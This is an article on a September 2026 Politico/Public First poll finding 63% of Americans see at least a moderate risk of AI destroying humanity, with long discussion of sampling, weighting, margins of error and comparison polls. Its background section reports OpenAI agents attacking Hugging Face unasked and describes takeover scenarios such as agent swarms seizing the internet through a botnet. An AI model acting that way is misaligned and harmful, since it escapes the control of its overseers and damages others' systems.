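# The September 2026 Politico/Public First poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity

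## The poll, the firm that ran it and the events just before it

In a September 2026 poll for the news organisation Politico, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI and 31% wanted it to continue.

Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, and Politico published the results on 16 September. These details come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, which rounds the main result to about two-thirds. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact figure of 63%, which combines three answers ranging from a moderate risk to near certainty.

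### What "destroying humanity" means

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that AI kills all people. "Destroy humanity", the phrase in news reports of the poll, is slightly broader, since a respondent could take it to include the ruin of civilisation with some survivors. People who take extinction risk seriously describe two main ways it could happen, loss of control and misuse.

Loss of control means that people build AI systems that pursue goals nobody chose, and then cannot stop them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a loop called recursive self-improvement. He writes that this loop, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the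 systems. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Everyone could survive that. For it to lead to extinction, the systems would also have to keep growing more capable, gain money or machinery or influence over people, and end up treating humans as an obstacle or taking what humans need to live. Amodei writes only that the damage would keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The later steps are forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, and a doubter can reject any one of them.

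In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the user is a terrorist or a hostile government. Amodei gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples. Bioterrorism matters more for extinction because a pathogen spreads by itself. If a model could guide an untrained person through work that now takes a skilled laboratory, many more people could start an epidemic. Whether any epidemic could kill everyone is a separate question.

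The main reason for doubt in the news coverage of early September was the motives of AI companies. The companies have themselves talked up the threat to humanity, which sceptics see as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether such an industry should police itself.

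This objection weakens the testimony of a chief executive more than that of an employee who resigns and attacks his employer. It also does not show whether the danger is real, because a warning that serves the speaker's interests may still be correct.

### The week before the poll

The public learned over the summer that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, write that such incidents made the fear of losing control of AI seem less remote. They say the public debate revived with a resignation on 8 September.

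On that day, a Tuesday, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and said that some of the people building AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt.

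Within a day, Coxon had support from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 9 September in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Senator Bernie Sanders took up the warning the same day. That week, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, also urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late.

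Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. The essay is about 3,800 words long (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Its central demand is that AI companies make their models more capable at a slower pace. Amodei gives two reasons, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident. He concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

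The essay's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would partly require legal help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says explicitly that "pacing" does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

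He wants a slowdown now, but in 2023 he thought one made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models show how things go wrong, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on companies using the time to work on safety.

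Two rivals, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and owns the AI company xAI, agreed almost at once. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on the news agencies AFP and Reuters, reported their support alongside President Donald Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

Public First began its interviews the next day, so respondents answered within a week of Coxon's posts and just after the heads of three competing AI companies had called for slower progress. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, linked the poll to these events and read it as a sign that the public largely believed what AI leaders were saying. The order of events alone cannot show that, since people may have held the same views a month earlier.

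### Public First and the Politico Poll

Public First describes itself in *How We Help Clients* as a policy, research, opinion and strategy consultancy. Besides polling, it produces economic studies and advises companies, governments and foundations on how to deal with policymakers. It has offices in London and Washington and belongs to the British Polling Council, the association of British polling firms.

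Rachel Wolf and James Frayne founded Public First. Since 2025 it has belonged to Stonehaven Global Holdings, a group of about 150 consultants whose services include advocacy and public communications. Wolf stayed on as chief executive and said at the time that the firm could now also help clients "campaign to change policy", Bater (2025) reported for the firm in *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion*.

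Several of Public First's clients have a direct stake in AI. The firm displays the logos of Google, Microsoft and Meta among the brands it has worked for, beside Visa, AstraZeneca and the energy company EDF. TikTok commissioned it to assess how much the platform adds to the European Union's economy. Public First's *The Parent Voice Project launches with the biggest ever poll of parents* also lists polling commissioned by the BBC and work paid for by the King's Trust, a British youth charity, on what young people think about AI and jobs. These ties give little reason to suspect the 63%, because a pollster that wanted to please Google or Meta would not go looking for a majority who think that AI may destroy humanity.

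Public First is Politico's official research partner. It runs the Politico Poll, which surveys the United States every month and the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany together every quarter. The September poll is part of this series, so Politico did not need to set up a new operation in the few days after Coxon's resignation. Public First's US polling for Politico goes back at least to July 2025, when Walkden (2025), in *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs*, announced a survey of US adults on trade. The firm had also polled Americans about AI before. Public First (2023) asked 2,052 US adults a long set of questions on the subject, a sample of nearly the same size.

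### Panels, weighting and the margin of error

The quality of a poll depends on how the pollster finds respondents. Many online polls draw their sample from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, took its 1,202 respondents from several of these panels, run by companies such as Cint and Dynata. Opt-in panels are quick and cheap, but people who volunteer for surveys may differ from people who never would, and nobody knows exactly how.

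A probability panel avoids most of that problem because its organisers recruit by random selection, which gives almost everyone in the population a known chance of being invited. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults from such a panel. Its members also answer online, so the word "online" doesn't show which kind of panel a pollster used. Anadolu's account describes the Politico poll as online but gives no other details about recruitment.

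Either kind of sample will contain too many of some groups and too few of others. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others, until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If young men make up 12% of the population but only 8% of a sample, each of them counts as one and a half people. The corrections can be large. In the Maryland survey, weights ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent could count 18 times as much as another.

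A poll's results also depend on which traits the pollster weights by. For its 2023 poll of Americans, Public First weighted by age and gender in combination, and by race, education and state. It used raking, which adjusts the sample to one trait at a time and repeats the process until all of them fit. Some pollsters also weight by past vote. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago, weights to the actual result and turnout of the 2024 presidential election, which guards against a sample with too many supporters of one candidate. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster has not measured. If people who worry about technology are less likely to join panels than calmer people of the same age, race, education and vote, the poll will understate the worry, and the pollster will not be able to tell from the weights.

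The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling would usually leave the result. For a simple random sample, pollsters calculate it as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 makes the range wide enough to cover 95 samples out of 100. The margin is widest when p is one half, and with 2,064 respondents it comes to 2.2 percentage points, exactly the figure published with the Politico poll. A result of 50% would therefore stand for something between about 48% and 52%.

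Weighting increases a poll's true margin of error, because a sample in which a few people count heavily carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by a number called the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68, so its 1,330 respondents gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 790, and the margin grows from 2.7 points to about 3.5. Smaller groups within a poll have wider margins, such as 4.4 points for 500 people before adjusting for weighting.

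All of this covers only chance. Fox News (2026) notes with its polls that the wording and order of questions can also influence the results. Recruiting an unrepresentative sample would shift every figure without changing the published margin. In a British poll of 3,140 adults, Public First (2022) said that, judging by polls at past general elections, a party's true support had a 9 in 10 chance of lying within 4 points of the estimate. The margin-of-error formula alone would give less than 2 points for a sample of that size, though a pollster who estimates votes must also predict who will vote.

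## What Americans answered about the risk, and how far the sample supports it

Public First asked 2,064 US adults how great a risk they saw that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune and Landymore together report the answers of 85% of them.

| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |
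| Very small risk or none | 22% | 85% |
| Not reported | 15% | 100% |

The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk are the sum of the top three rows.

Neither report accounts for the remaining 15% (which could be 14% or 16% because of rounding). Most of these people probably said they did not know. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a Russian-language report on the same six-country survey, lists no answer between a moderate risk and a very low one. Public First's questions about AI also tend to leave about this many people undecided. On the September poll's question about a pause, 48% and 31% chose the two main answers, which leaves 21%. In Britain, Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reported that 21% of all adults, and 27% of those with an opinion, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI, which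 implies that about a fifth of the sample had no opinion.

Some of the 15% may have chosen an answer such as "a small risk" that the news reports left out, in which case more than 22% of Americans think the risk is low. If all of the 15% were undecided, 74% of the people with an opinion saw at least a moderate risk (63 divided by 85). A pollster who leaves out the undecided, or doesn't offer "don't know" as an answer, could therefore publish a much higher figure than 63% without finding any more concern.

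The Express Tribune reported concern across gender and age groups but gave no percentages for either. With a sample this size, only fairly large differences between groups would exceed the margin of error. If half the respondents were women, each sex would number about 1,030, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be 4.3 points before any allowance for weighting. With five equal age groups, the margin on the gap between any two would be nearly 7 points. The news reports said that 70% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

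### What a "moderate risk" could mean

The answer options in Public First's poll were words without percentages, and the news reports give no time span. The Express Tribune writes of AI "eventually" destroying humanity, but that may be the news agency's word rather than the pollster's. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity within ten years and someone who expects it within a thousand could both have answered "almost certain".

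The word "risk" also covers both how likely something is and how bad it would be, so two people who both put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5% could give different answers. One might call the risk moderate because 5% is a low number, while the other might call it significant because they wouldn't board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

"Almost certain" is the only answer that clearly describes a probability, but the press read it in two ways. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) took the 17% to mean that human demise is almost certain. Landymore took it to mean that AI almost certainly *could* wipe everyone out. The second belief is much weaker, since someone may think AI will be able to destroy humanity but expect people to prevent it. Which belief the 17% meant depends partly on the exact wording of the question.

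"Moderate" was the mildest of the three answers that make up the 63%, and the most common, accounting for 41% of that group. If Politico had counted only answers of "significant" or higher, it would have reported a minority of 37%. "Moderate" was also the median response among people who gave an answer.

Some of the people who answered "moderate" may have had no firm view. The scale seems to have had five steps, with "moderate" in the middle and "very small" and "none" below it, and people who haven't thought much about a question often choose the middle answer. If "moderate" is counted as neutral, 37% of Americans are on the alarmed side and 22% on the calm side. That is a 15-point lead for alarm, compared with 41 points in the usual count, which treats "moderate" as alarmed.

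*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) also reported a US survey by Public First, conducted that year, in which 22% of Americans saw a greater than 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years. That is about a third of the 63% in September 2026. Between the two surveys, AI became more capable and the news much more frightening, so part of the difference may be a real change of opinion. But the 2024 question also set a higher threshold. Someone who saw a 3% chance would not have been counted in the 22%, and could easily have chosen "moderate" in 2026.

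The 2024 survey shows how much the result can depend on the question. Its question about the chance of extinction put the share of alarmed Americans at 22%. Public First also asked people to suppose that a highly advanced superintelligence arrived within thirty years, and 40% thought it likely that it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. These are different beliefs, but a headline writer could describe either figure as the share of Americans who think AI threatens humanity.

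### How the press described the 63%

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a follow-up article in which Politico wrote that 63% saw "a real possibility" of AI destroying humanity. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) uses "real risk" for the French results. This wording fairly summarizes the answers from "moderate" up, though it makes the three answers sound like one opinion.

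However, the same phrase can produce a very different number when it is used in a question. In its 2023 British survey, Public First gave people a list of dangers and asked which carried a real risk of causing a breakdown in human civilisation within fifty years. AI was picked by 20%, the lowest share for any danger on the list. The format may partly explain this result. Dupont and colleagues note, about another question in that survey, that people who can tick several options do not always tick everything they agree with.

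Common Dreams put "fear" in its headline, and Landymore's described the majority of Americans as "terrified". Both words name an emotion, but the respondents had estimated a risk. People can hold a gloomy estimate without much feeling, as most do about their own chance of heart disease. When Public First asked Britons how they felt about AI in 2023, 46% said they were curious and 17% said they were scared, although 49% were worried about AI as a danger over the next fifty years. Curiosity was still the most common answer among Americans a year later, though Dupont and colleagues found that they chose negative emotions about a fifth more often than before. Fear may well have spread since then, but the 63% doesn't measure it, and the 26% who answered "moderate" are especially unlikely to be terrified.

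Landymore also changed "moderate risk" to a "moderate" chance. A moderate chance of rain is perhaps one in three, and few respondents can have meant that humanity is that likely to die out. Talking Points Memo made a similar change by describing the poll as about the odds of extinction.

Talking Points Memo treated the result as a sign of how deep negative opinion of AI runs, but a single question about risk measures only how many people hold a view, not how strongly they hold it. The same article rightly cautions that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will destroy humanity. Most respondents have no special knowledge of the subject, and the experts disagree.

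According to The Express Tribune's sub-headline, about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". This rounds 63% up by almost 4 points and omits "at least", which makes the "almost certain" answers seem milder than they were. "Warn" is also misleading, because respondents were only answering a pollster's question. It would be more careful to say that most American adults rated the risk as moderate or higher when a pollster asked them.

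### The margin of error

The published margin of error of 2.2 points is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,064), the standard formula for a result of 50%. The margin is 2.1 points for the 63% result and 1.6 points for the 17% result.

The published figure matches this calculation exactly, so it probably doesn't account for weighting. CBS News (2026) surveyed the same number of US adults, 2,064, in May and published a margin of 2.7 points. If weighting explains the whole difference, the CBS poll had a design effect of about 1.6, close to the 1.68 that the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported for its survey. A design effect of 1.68 would give a sample of 2,064 a margin of 2.8 points. Public First's weights may have varied more or less than Annenberg's.

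A margin of nearly 3 points would put the 63% between about 60% and 66%, well above half, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the majority. Chance is also unlikely to explain why "moderate" was more common than "significant", because their shares differ by 6 points and the margin on that difference is 3.7 with a design effect of 1.6. But the 3-point gap between "significant" and "almost certain" is just inside its margin of 3.3, so a second sample could reverse their order.

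A larger sample would shrink the published margin of error, but it would not reduce errors that the margin leaves out, such as those caused by a leading question, careless answers, or differences between people who join survey panels and those who don't.

### What Public First published about the method

Searches for the September 2026 poll turned up no tables, exact question wording or description of the weighting, though Public First often posts full tables for its polls. Walkden linked to them for the firm's Politico poll on tariffs. Public First's *New polling for Tools for Humanity* linked to them for a British survey of January 2026, and its *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)* linked to them for a survey on extreme risks in late 2024.

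The order of the questions matters most here. The same survey asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. If that question came before the one about risk, some respondents would probably have rated the risk higher because they had just read about the warnings. The full questionnaire would show which came first.

The missing weighting method matters less for the main result. In its surveys for Tools for Humanity and CLTR, Public First weighted by age and gender in combination, by region, and by social grade, a British classification based on occupation. For its 2023 poll of Americans, it also used race and education. Neither method includes past vote, so the September sample may have contained too many supporters of one candidate. But Harris voters and Trump voters differed by only 10 points on the risk. If the share of Harris voters in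 the sample were 5 points too high and the share of Trump voters 5 points too low, the total would be off by half a point (5% of 10 points).

Education could matter more, and so could interest in technology, which pollsters rarely weight by. Nobody can repeat the calculation for these traits without a breakdown of the results by each one.

### Who joins a panel

The poll's speed suggests that its respondents came from an opt-in panel. Public First interviewed 2,064 people in three days, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center took more than a month to reach 1,330 members of a probability panel. This is weak evidence, because some pollsters survey probability panels quickly too.

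An opt-in panel could bias the result in either direction. Its members spend time online, so they may be more likely than other people to have seen Jacob Coxon's posts in the week before the poll. But they may also use AI more and find it less alarming.

The bias would have to be strong to create a false majority. If exactly half of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, the poll would show 63% only if those people were 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to end up in the sample (63 divided by 37), even after weighting. A gap that wide seems unlikely unless the invitation mentioned AI. A smaller gap is easy to imagine. If people who saw a risk were 1.25 times as likely to take part, the true figure would be 58%.

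Elections offer some evidence of how far off Public First's polls tend to be. An error of 13 points would be more than three times the 4-point range that the firm gave for a party's support in 2022. The comparison favors the September poll a little, because pollsters can adjust election samples to match the last election's result, but no official count exists of Americans who think AI might destroy humanity.

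### Careless and insincere answers

Members of opt-in panels usually earn a small reward for each survey. Some click through without reading, and others give the most outrageous answer for fun. Pew Research Center has warned that such respondents can make rare or extreme opinions look far more common than they are. Pollsters can catch some of them with trick questions or by removing people who finish implausibly fast. The Express Tribune's account of the method does not mention any such checks.

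The damage depends on how many careless respondents there are and on what they click. If they make up a share c of the sample, and a share q of them pick a particular answer, then

sincere share = (published share − c × q) / (1 − c).

The table below uses an assumed rate of 5% careless respondents as an example, since no measured rate exists for the September poll.

| What the careless 5% click | "Almost certain" among the rest | At least a moderate risk among the rest |
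|---|---|---|
| Any of six answers at random | 17.0% | 63.7% |
| Always "almost certain" | 12.6% | 61.1% |
| Always "no risk" | 17.9% | 66.3% |

Random clicking barely changes the 17%, because someone picking blindly among the six answers (five levels of risk and "don't know") would choose each about 17% of the time. Respondents who always choose the top answer distort the figure far more. Removing 5% of the sample for doing this gives (17 − 5) / 95, or 12.6%, and excludes more than a quarter of the people who appeared to think doom was nearly certain. Removing the same 5% lowers the 63% by only 2 points, because they make up a smaller share of that group.

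A majority would remain under the even harsher assumption that everyone who answered "almost certain" was joking or not reading. Excluding them leaves 83% of the sample, and the 46% of all respondents who chose "significant" or "moderate" make up 55% of that remainder. The figure would fall below half only if a good number of the people who chose these less dramatic answers were also insincere, and people answering as a joke have little reason to choose "moderate".

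So the 17% deserves more suspicion than the 63%, and an earlier Public First survey gives another reason to doubt it. In 2024 the firm asked Americans about several threats on the same scale. In that survey, 22% saw a greater than 10% chance that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity within 100 years, and about 17% saw a chance that high for an asteroid. Impacts like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happen roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century. About one American in six therefore gave an answer at least 100,000 times too high.

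Some of those people were probably careless, and others may have struggled with percentages or sincerely misjudged the danger. Whatever the cause, a sizeable group seems ready to give a high figure for almost any catastrophe on a list, so the useful results in the 2024 survey are the differences between catastrophes. AI was 5 points above the asteroid and 8 points below climate change. Neither The Express Tribune nor Landymore reports such a comparison for September 2026. If Public First had asked about the asteroid on the same scale as AI, the answers would have given some idea of how many of the 17% were thinking about AI in particular.

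## How the result compares with other US polls on AI ending humanity

The share of Americans who take seriously the possibility that AI will end humanity ranges from 9% in an April 2023 poll to 73% in a September 2026 poll. A change of opinion explains only part of the gap, because pollsters also asked different questions. They have asked how great the risk is, how much it worries people, and how likely AI is to end humanity, either someday or within a set number of years.

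Two Anthropic employees estimated in September that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity within ten years, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the Politico poll by the Russian state news agency. Someone who agreed with them could call the risk significant, feel very concerned about it, and still rate extinction within ten years as only slightly likely.

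### Level of risk

Public First asked respondents how high they thought the risk was. English-language reports combined the answers for small risk and no risk, but Sputnik gave them separately, at 15% and 7%. Another 15% of respondents could not answer. Excluding those who saw no risk or could not answer leaves 78% who saw at least some risk.

Poll results also depend on who or what the question says is at risk. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, in which 48.6% rated AI as very or extremely risky for society. Only 34.7%, about 14 points fewer, gave the same rating to the risk for the average American. Neither figure measures belief in extinction, since someone may call AI extremely risky for society because of job losses or fake videos.

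In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed. The Politico poll's figures more than three years later were very close, at 63% and 22%. But survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and a threat to humanity's future can mean much less than its destruction.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days after the Politico results, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A respondent could take that to mean a single fatal accident, so this was not a poll on extinction.

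### Worry and concern

The oldest of these questions comes from Monmouth University in New Jersey. *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (Monmouth University Poll, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 1,005 adults, conducted between 30 March and 2 April 2015. It asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In total, 44% said they were worried, with 16% very worried and 28% somewhat worried. Monmouth University Poll (2023) put the same question to a random sample of 805 adults by telephone in January 2023, and the total was 55%.

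Monmouth's wording makes it easy to express worry, because the threat only has to be possible, it can come at any time, and humanity might survive it. In the spring of 2023, YouGov, an online polling company, asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about a more definite outcome, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). That is 9 points below Monmouth's result from a few months earlier, though the two pollsters also recruited respondents differently.

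The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, two weeks after the Politico poll. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found 38% of adults very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. This wording is as loose as Monmouth's, because someone who thinks a future system has a remote chance of endangering humanity can sincerely answer "somewhat concerned".

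How worried people are about extinction depends on more than how probable they think it is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own poll in April 2023, pointed out that respondents could take YouGov's question to be about how probable extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI that shares its title with Public First's reports. They write that questions about concern often leave unclear whether people are taking the likelihood into account or imagining that the danger is real. Almost anyone would be concerned in the second case.

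Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Respondents reported less worry than in YouGov's poll, even though YouGov asked only about extinction and this question covered every harm from AI, including lost jobs. People can express concern about extinction when a pollster asks but rarely think about it otherwise.

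General unease about AI probably raises the figures too. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, without naming any danger. According to that month's release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned was the same in September, when the question was about human survival. Some people may have answered the September question based on how they felt about AI as a whole.

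Another YouGov survey suggests that people don't reason carefully when they answer such questions. In that survey, 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 46% for AI in 2023. AI is a technology, so the broader question should produce at least as much concern. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but naming AI probably also brings a definite story to mind, unlike "a technology".

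Quinnipiac found 73% of respondents concerned, 10 points more than the 63% in the Politico poll who saw at least a moderate risk. Almost all of this difference comes from people who gave no opinion, who made up 15% of the Politico sample and 2% of Quinnipiac's. Telephone interviewers usually record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it, whereas online surveys often display it as an option. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll and 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's (73 divided by 98).

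The close match is partly luck, because "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned" don't mean the same thing. But it still suggests that Public First didn't find a majority only because worried people sign up for surveys. If that were the reason, Quinnipiac would probably have found much less concern, because it calls random landline and mobile numbers and people can't volunteer for its poll as they can for an opt-in panel.

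In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 63% in the Politico poll may also have been thinking of terrorists or governments using AI, even though the week's news was mostly about companies losing control of their systems.

### Likelihood, with and without a deadline

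Questions about how likely extinction is are less ambiguous than questions about "concern", but the answers depend heavily on the period asked about. YouGov set no time limit when it asked in the spring of 2023, and Rethink Priorities reports that 44% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (17% very likely and 27% somewhat likely).

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, and 53% thought it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. The published margin of error was 3.1 points, so the true figure could be close to half. The question came late in a long questionnaire, after questions about whether respondents saw too much AI-made content and whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Chatbot users had also answered whether chatbots made them dumber. These earlier questions could have made respondents more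 pessimistic about AI, although 85% of the chatbot users had also just said that they found chatbots helpful.

In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". The same respondents answered both questions on the same scale, so the 13-point difference comes from the time limit alone.

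A simple calculation shows why "someday" matters so much. If the chance of destruction is 10% in each decade, and stays the same for as long as humanity survives, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − 0.9^(T/10).

A constant 10% risk per decade adds up to 41% over fifty years, 65% over a century and 96% over three centuries. Someone who believes in such a risk should call destruction unlikely within fifty years and nearly certain "someday". But many people who worry about AI expect the next few decades to be the most dangerous, so a longer period would add less to their estimates.

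The answer scales also differ, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap between YouGov's 44% and Rethink Priorities' 22%. A person who thinks extinction has a small but real chance might choose "somewhat likely" from YouGov's list and "slightly likely" from Rethink Priorities', and would then count only toward YouGov's total. Rethink Priorities also excluded people who failed attention checks, but they were too few to account for much of the difference. It excluded 79 of the 2,523 people sampled (3%), including those who did not consent or did not answer.

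Some respondents may have understated their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To test this, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, because people who hide an embarrassing view may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who held the view themselves. The gap could mean that some people understated their own fears or that they overestimated everyone else's, and the results do not show which.

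The threat from AI looks even smaller when polls ask people to compare it with other dangers. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes, and 55% included nuclear war. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may draw overly strong conclusions from polls that measure concern about AI separately from other concerns. However, the Rethink Priorities poll is now old, and people can consider nuclear war the greater danger and still see a serious risk from AI.

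### The polls side by side

The table lists the main results in order of date. Each result combines the answers that the pollster or the press counted as alarmed.

| Date | Pollster | Sample type | Question form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | Telephone, 1,005 | Worry | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | Random, telephone, 805 | Worry | 55% |
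| Spring 2023 | YouGov | Opt-in online panel, 20,810 | Concern | 46% |
| Spring 2023 | YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities | Opt-in online panel | Likelihood, no time limit | 44% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Opt-in online pool, 2,444 | Likelihood within 10 years | 9% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Opt-in online pool, 2,444 | Likelihood within 50 years | 22% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Online, 4,415 | Agree or disagree that AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% |
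| 2024 | Public First | US adults | More than a 10% chance within 100 years | 22% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Opt-in online panel, 1,770 | Likelihood "someday" | 53% |
| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | Online, probably opt-in, 2,064 | Level of risk | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Random, telephone | Concern | 73% |

These results differ more by how the question was asked than by when it was asked. In 2023 alone, they range from 9% to 61%. The three results from questions about how likely AI is to end humanity within a set period are all 22% or lower, while every other result is at least 44%.

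The type of sample matters less, but it may explain some of the variation. Telephone polls reach people who rarely use computers. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 56% of those who did not rely on technology at all were worried about the threat to humanity, compared with 36% of those who relied on it a great deal. If people who rely less on technology are still more worried, an online poll would tend to understate public worry.

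Education made an even larger difference in 2015, when 54% of people with a high school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. If Public First's sample had 10 points too many graduates and 10 points too few people without any college education, a 26-point gap would lower the national result by 2.6 points, slightly more than the published margin of error. The gap may have narrowed since 2015, when far fewer people had heard of AI.

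Differences by age show most clearly that worry and perceived likelihood are different things. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, worry was highest among people aged 55 and over, at 61%, and lowest among those under 35, at 46%. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that older people were less inclined to think that AI would cause extinction. Perhaps older people find the prospect more upsetting even though they consider it less probable.

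The reversal could also come from the samples. Young people on opt-in panels sometimes give absurd answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question on its probability panel, the figure was 3%. Rethink Priorities drew its respondents from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. Its attention checks would have caught people who did not read the questions, but not those who read them and answered as a joke.

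Rethink Priorities tried to correct for the make-up of its sample using multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how people with each combination of traits would answer, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how common that combination is in the population. The traits included age, sex, race, income, education and party.

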